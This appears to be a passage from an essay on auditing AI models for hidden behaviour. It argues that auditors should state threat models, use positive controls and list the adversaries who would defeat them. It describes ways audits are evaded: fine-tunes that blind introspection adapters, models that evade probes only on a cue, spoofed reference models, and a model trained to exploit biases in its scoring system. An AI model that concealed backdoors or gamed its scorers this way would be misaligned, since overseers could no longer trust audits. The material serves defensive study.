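As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will primarily check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Limits on talking to staff also matter, because an auditor often learns of an undocumented change from the engineer who made it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces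 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responds that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Auditors with more access also need enough people to use it. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A team in that position could easily miss a small change to one of many models.

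Anthropic chose Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. When Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described the negotiations in October, the companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms.

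Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also proposes a law with requirements for testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. For now, an embedded evaluator's access depends on what the developer agrees to, including which copy of the model the evaluator sees.

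## How an audit should state who controls the model at each stage

An embedded evaluator, an Illinois auditor and a clinic with a downloaded file can all report that they found nothing and mean quite different things. What their reports are worth depends on who could alter the model and when, which an auditor can simply state. Merrill and zekem complain that papers on auditing rarely do so. Their forum post asks researchers to answer three questions:

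1. When can the adversary act?
2. What can the adversary touch?
3. What does the adversary know about the audit, and can they adapt to it?

The answers make up a threat model, and they are enough to separate the clinic from the fine-tuning service. An auditor who reports on one particular model has to answer three more. The post mentions the first of these only in passing and leaves the other two open:

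4. Which reference does the auditor trust, and why?
5. Who can change the model after the verdict?
6. What ends the verdict's validity?

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will change, has a similar list and adds persistence, meaning whether the adversary's influence survives later fine-tuning, a replacement of the weights or a return to an earlier version. The clinic would need to know this before trying to fix a suspicious file by training it further. The survey also calls for a description of operating conditions when there is no attacker, which fits the case of the careless maintainer.

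### The precedent of adversarial images

Image recognition researchers learned to state threat models after an embarrassing few years. Many had proposed defences against adversarial images, which are pictures altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. They tested each defence with existing attacks, which nobody had designed to defeat it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. The claims held for two. The other seven shared a flaw that made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Attacks tailored to each of the seven overcame six completely and one partially, reducing one defence's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%.

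Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew rules from this experience in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defence needs a threat model because otherwise no experiment could contradict its claims. Its designers should then try to defeat it with attacks designed specifically against it, since surviving other attacks proves little. Critics have to stay within the limits stated in the threat model. An attack that exceeds them does not count as breaking the defence, though it may still be important.

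The image defences were better than introspection adapters in one respect, because they came with a statement of what they would withstand. Several allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8/256 of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues stayed within each defence's limit, so they could show that specific claims were wrong. Introspection adapters came without a stated threat model, so it is less clear whether Merrill and Medley broke them.

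Carlini and colleagues say that a designer of image defences may reasonably rule out tampering with weights and planting backdoors. An auditor of a downloaded model can't rule these out, because they are the reason for the audit. Anyone can measure whether an image stays within a limit on pixel changes, but a limit on who could write to a file relies on someone documenting access.

### What to assume the adversary knows

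Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An auditor following this principle would assume that EvilCorp knows which tool the clinic will use and how it works. This assumption is realistic, since Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters.

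An auditor may still keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that the adversary be unable to extract it by using the system. The clinic's private test prompts meet both conditions as long as the clinic runs the model on its own machines. If EvilCorp hosts the model, EvilCorp receives every prompt, so the list stops being secret once the auditor uses it. A provider's unpublished base model is hard to steal but very expensive to replace, so an audit shouldn't depend on its secrecy alone.

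*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) sets out these assumptions in a table. The paper proposes a way to detect whether the provider of a hosted model has substituted another. It assumes that the provider knows the probes, the decision threshold and the scoring formula. It excludes retraining the whole model to fit the probes, as well as sessions that nobody audits. Excluding retraining is a large limitation because the provider holds the weights and could retrain them, but readers can judge it for themselves because the paper states it. The paper also converts its false-positive rate per check to a rate per session, so 1% per check becomes up to 10% for a session with ten checks.

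### Showing that the tool works on this copy

When an audit tool reports nothing, the model may be clean or the tool may not be working. Medical laboratories tell the two apart with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test looks for. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong et al., 2026) shows how much an audit depends on having one.

Researchers tested whether the activations for one word of a text depend on later words, which should never happen in a model that writes from left to right. They ran two texts that differed only in the last token and compared the activations at every earlier position. In a model that works correctly, the difference is exactly zero. Three Falcon-H1 models gave zero at every position and appeared to pass. The researchers then inserted 24 faults into the models, and the test found none of them. As loaded on the researchers' computers, the models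 gave the same output for every input, so the comparison would have given zero with or without the faults.

Kim and colleagues recorded the three models as not audited. They accept a clean verdict only if the positive control passes on the same loaded checkpoint. Eight other models passed, and the audit traced all 192 inserted faults to the correct layer.

A short calculation gives the value of such a pass. If a tool detects a share d of faults, the chance that it detects all of n inserted faults is dⁿ. Setting dⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest d that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

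d = 0.05^(1/n)

If the test detects 24 of 24 inserted faults, d is 88%, and if it detects 10 of 10, d is 74%. These figures apply only to faults like the inserted ones. Kim and colleagues first used texts of 48 tokens. They later found that two released models let information leak backwards only in longer texts, above 256 tokens for Zamba2 and above 128 for Nemotron-H. A 48-token test would have cleared both models, even with a perfect score on the controls.

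Kim and colleagues were looking for programming errors, but the clinic could use their method to check for an adversary. It would fine-tune copies of EvilCorp's file to have harmless habits, such as always mentioning tidal pools, a behaviour Shenoy and colleagues used to train their adapters. It would also train the same habits into copies of the untouched base model, because an adapter misses some behaviours even when nobody has interfered. If the adapter reported the habits in the base model but not in EvilCorp's, its failure to report a behaviour involving EvilCorp's drugs would not be evidence that the model lacks one.

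Nobody seems to have tried this control on Merrill and Medley's altered models. The adapter stopped working on them almost entirely, so the control would probably have failed too, and the auditor would have reported no verdict instead of wrongly clearing the model. Passing the control is weaker evidence than failing it, because an adversary might leave the tool able to find planted habits but not the hidden one. The models in *Neural Chameleons* are similarly selective, evading probes only when a cue appears.

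### Publishing where the audit fails

A report can also list the adversaries who would defeat the audit. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) does this for an audit of open models. A model is "abliterated" when someone has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit compares the suspect model's activations and weights with those of a reference, and combines the two comparisons.

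Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models without working refusals and 37 harmless variants, and measured an AUROC of 0.95. On model families left out of the calibration, it caught 90% at a false-positive rate of 11%. If a platform received 1,000 uploads, 50 of them abliterated, the audit would flag 45 of those and about 105 harmless ones, so three flags in ten would be correct. Because the test included so few harmless models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would mean between about 29 and 209 false alarms in this example. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models manually rather than rejecting them.

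The paper then ranks three adversaries:

| Adversary | Knows the detector? | Can alter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who removed refusals by an unusual method | No | The model, before the audit | One of the two comparisons may miss it, but the combination catches it |
| Someone who names the reference | Yes | The choice of reference | The audit fails, with no training needed |
| The owner of the weights | Yes | The weights, through further training | The audit failed on the one model tested |

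In the last case, the trained model passed the audit even though a separate safety filter judged all 20 of its test answers unsafe. Hurtado calls the audit "effective triage, not tamper-proofing". Publishing such a list helps an adversary somewhat, but by Kerckhoffs's principle the auditor should have assumed that the adversary already knew what was on it. Hurtado withholds the evasive model's weights.

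The middle row shows why an audit needs a trusted reference. Both comparisons measure distance from the reference, so an uploader who can choose it can influence the result. Hurtado would accept a reference only if its publisher has signed its hash or hardware has attested its origin. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake matters less. When Hurtado compared an abliterated model with an untampered but wrong relative, the weight measure fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the abliteration.

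*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces TRACE, an audit with the same requirement. TRACE looks for harmful fine-tuning in the model's weights, without querying the model or seeing its training data. It needs a trusted base model and a frozen collection of reference fine-tunes, so the auditor has to protect that collection as well.

### A downloaded fine-tune

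An auditor can now fill in a row for each stage. In the clinic's case, the adversary is EvilCorp and the tool is an introspection adapter made for the base model.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What EvilCorp can alter | What EvilCorp knows of the audit | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Base developer | Nothing | Nothing yet | None: the clinic takes the base model on trust |
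| Calibration | Toolmaker | Nothing | The published tool and method | Base model, matching its developer's hash |
| Fine-tuning and delivery | EvilCorp | Every weight | The same, and it can rehearse | None |
| Reading | Clinic | Nothing | Nothing about the private prompts and planted habits | Base model, private prompts |
| Use | Clinic | Nothing, unless the clinic installs an update | The verdict, if the clinic publishes it | Hash of the audited file |

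The third row limits what the auditor may say. With invented figures, the strongest claim might read:

> The adapter reported 17 of the 20 habits planted in copies of the file with hash H, and 18 of 20 in the base model. It reported no steering towards EvilCorp's products. EvilCorp had the weights after the adapter's release, so this result does not rule out a behaviour designed to evade the adapter.

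Without the planted habits, the auditor could say only that the adapter found nothing, provided that EvilCorp did not prepare the file. If the controls failed, the auditor could report no finding from the adapter. If the clinic calibrated a probe on the received file, the auditor could make a firmer claim about the behaviour the probe was fitted to, but not about behaviour that depends on an unknown cue.

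### A fine-tuning service

Here the adversary is the customer, who never holds the weights.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What the customer can alter | What the customer knows of the audit | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Provider | Nothing | Nothing yet | The provider's own records |
| Calibration | Provider | Nothing | Published tools, which it can try out if the base model is public | Base model |
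| Fine-tuning | Provider | The training data, and any settings left open | The same, and whether earlier jobs passed | Base model |
| Reading | Provider | Nothing | Nothing about the planted behaviours | Base model, planted behaviours |
| Use | Provider | Only its own prompts | That the job passed | Hash of the audited weights |

The provider can rule out a direct rewrite of the weights by the customer and give measured error rates for the rest. For an audit like that of Egler and colleagues, in round figures, it could claim that the job passed a test that catches half of the known kinds of attack and flags 1% of harmless jobs. If one job in 100 is malicious, the chance that a job is malicious although it passed is

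(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

A pass thus lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%. It lowers it by less if the customer uses an attack unlike any in the test set.

The provider also shouldn't present the tool's findings as a complete list. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scores its answers. The model's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of these biases with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the purpose of exploiting them, which was to get high scores.

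### A closed model queried from outside

If the auditor can only send questions, the provider is the adversary and holds the weights throughout.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What the provider can alter | What the provider knows of the audit | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Everything | Published methods | None |
| Choosing the questions | Provider | Everything | Nothing about unsent questions | Questions with independently known answers |
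| Reading | Provider | Weights, instructions, filters, routing | Every question sent, and perhaps who is asking | The same answers, if the auditor keeps them private |
| Use | Provider | Everything | The whole exchange | Dated copies of the answers |

The auditor can vouch for the answers that particular accounts received to particular questions on particular dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example statement for this kind of access, in which auditors report that they tested a system through the provider's interface for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The statement includes the duration and the access, and the paper adds that audits at this level cannot detect intentional concealment. An auditor who drew the questions at random can also state a bound on how often ordinary users would see a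 different result. If the provider attests which model produced each answer, the claim can name that model instead of the dates.

The audit tool may itself be a closed model. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of clinical decision networks and diagnosed faults in them. The researchers accessed it by a general name instead of a dated version, so they state that their results describe the model as Anthropic served it that day. They also label the verdicts it gave only after the interface told it to continue past a limit. An auditor who uses such a tool needs a second table for it, because its provider could change it between calibration and reading even if nobody touched the audited model.

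When nobody can say who held the weights at some stage, the auditor should enter "unknown" and treat that stage as open to the adversary. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

### When the verdict lapses

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and to lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. They admit there is no consensus yet on which changes are material. For the clinic, the simplest rule is that the verdict expires whenever the model's hash changes. This includes small updates, because even routine fine-tuning often makes a probe stale.

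Such a rule is impractical for a hosted product that changes constantly, so Brundage and colleagues would base the timing of reviews on the rate of change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the settings and answers continuously.

A verdict can also stop being valid even if nobody changes the model. The private prompts may leak, somebody may find that the trusted base model had a backdoor, or a researcher may publish an attack on the audit tool. If the auditor lists these events in the report, the clinic will know to call back when one occurs.

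### Is a fully adaptive adversary too much to assume?

Requiring an auditor to assume an adversary who knows the tool and adapts to it raises two serious objections. Almost no current audit would support a clean verdict, so readers may conclude that auditing is pointless, and audits that met the requirement would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. The top two could cost several million dollars a year, and the highest, which is meant to withstand determined and well-funded cheating, is not feasible today. Most clinics could not afford even the lowest level.

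Real attackers also have limited budgets. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that research often assumes an attacker has either full knowledge and abilities or none, whereas attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. For example, EvilCorp may not bother to defeat a tool that few of its customers use.

However, the effort that evasion takes is a weak reason to rule out an adversary when that effort is small. Merrill and zekem put the processor time for preparing a file against Safe LoRA at about five minutes, and Hurtado's reference spoofer needs no computing. Excluding adversaries by their access is safer than excluding them by their effort, because an auditor can check who was able to write to a file but can't check how hard they tried. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to test against an adversary even if none is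 likely, because if someone who searches hard for a failure can't find one, chance is unlikely to produce one either. The reverse doesn't follow. *Towards Safe World Models* states that evidence about random corruption does not count as evidence about an adaptive adversary.

The better response to the charge that an audit is worthless is to claim less for it. An audit that catches only unprepared suppliers is still useful to a platform with thousands of uploads, because most of their makers have never heard of the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level as the starting point for all frontier developers, even though it cannot detect concealment. Stating the limits takes almost no work compared with the audit, since the tables above need only a few facts about who had the file.

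Readers of a narrow claim may remember the verdict and forget the conditions. A company may even prefer a narrow audit for that reason. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet their commitments in form but not in substance. The auditor can at least put the condition in the same sentence as the verdict. "No hidden behaviour found, provided the supplier did not prepare the file for this test" is harder to misquote than a verdict with the condition in an appendix.
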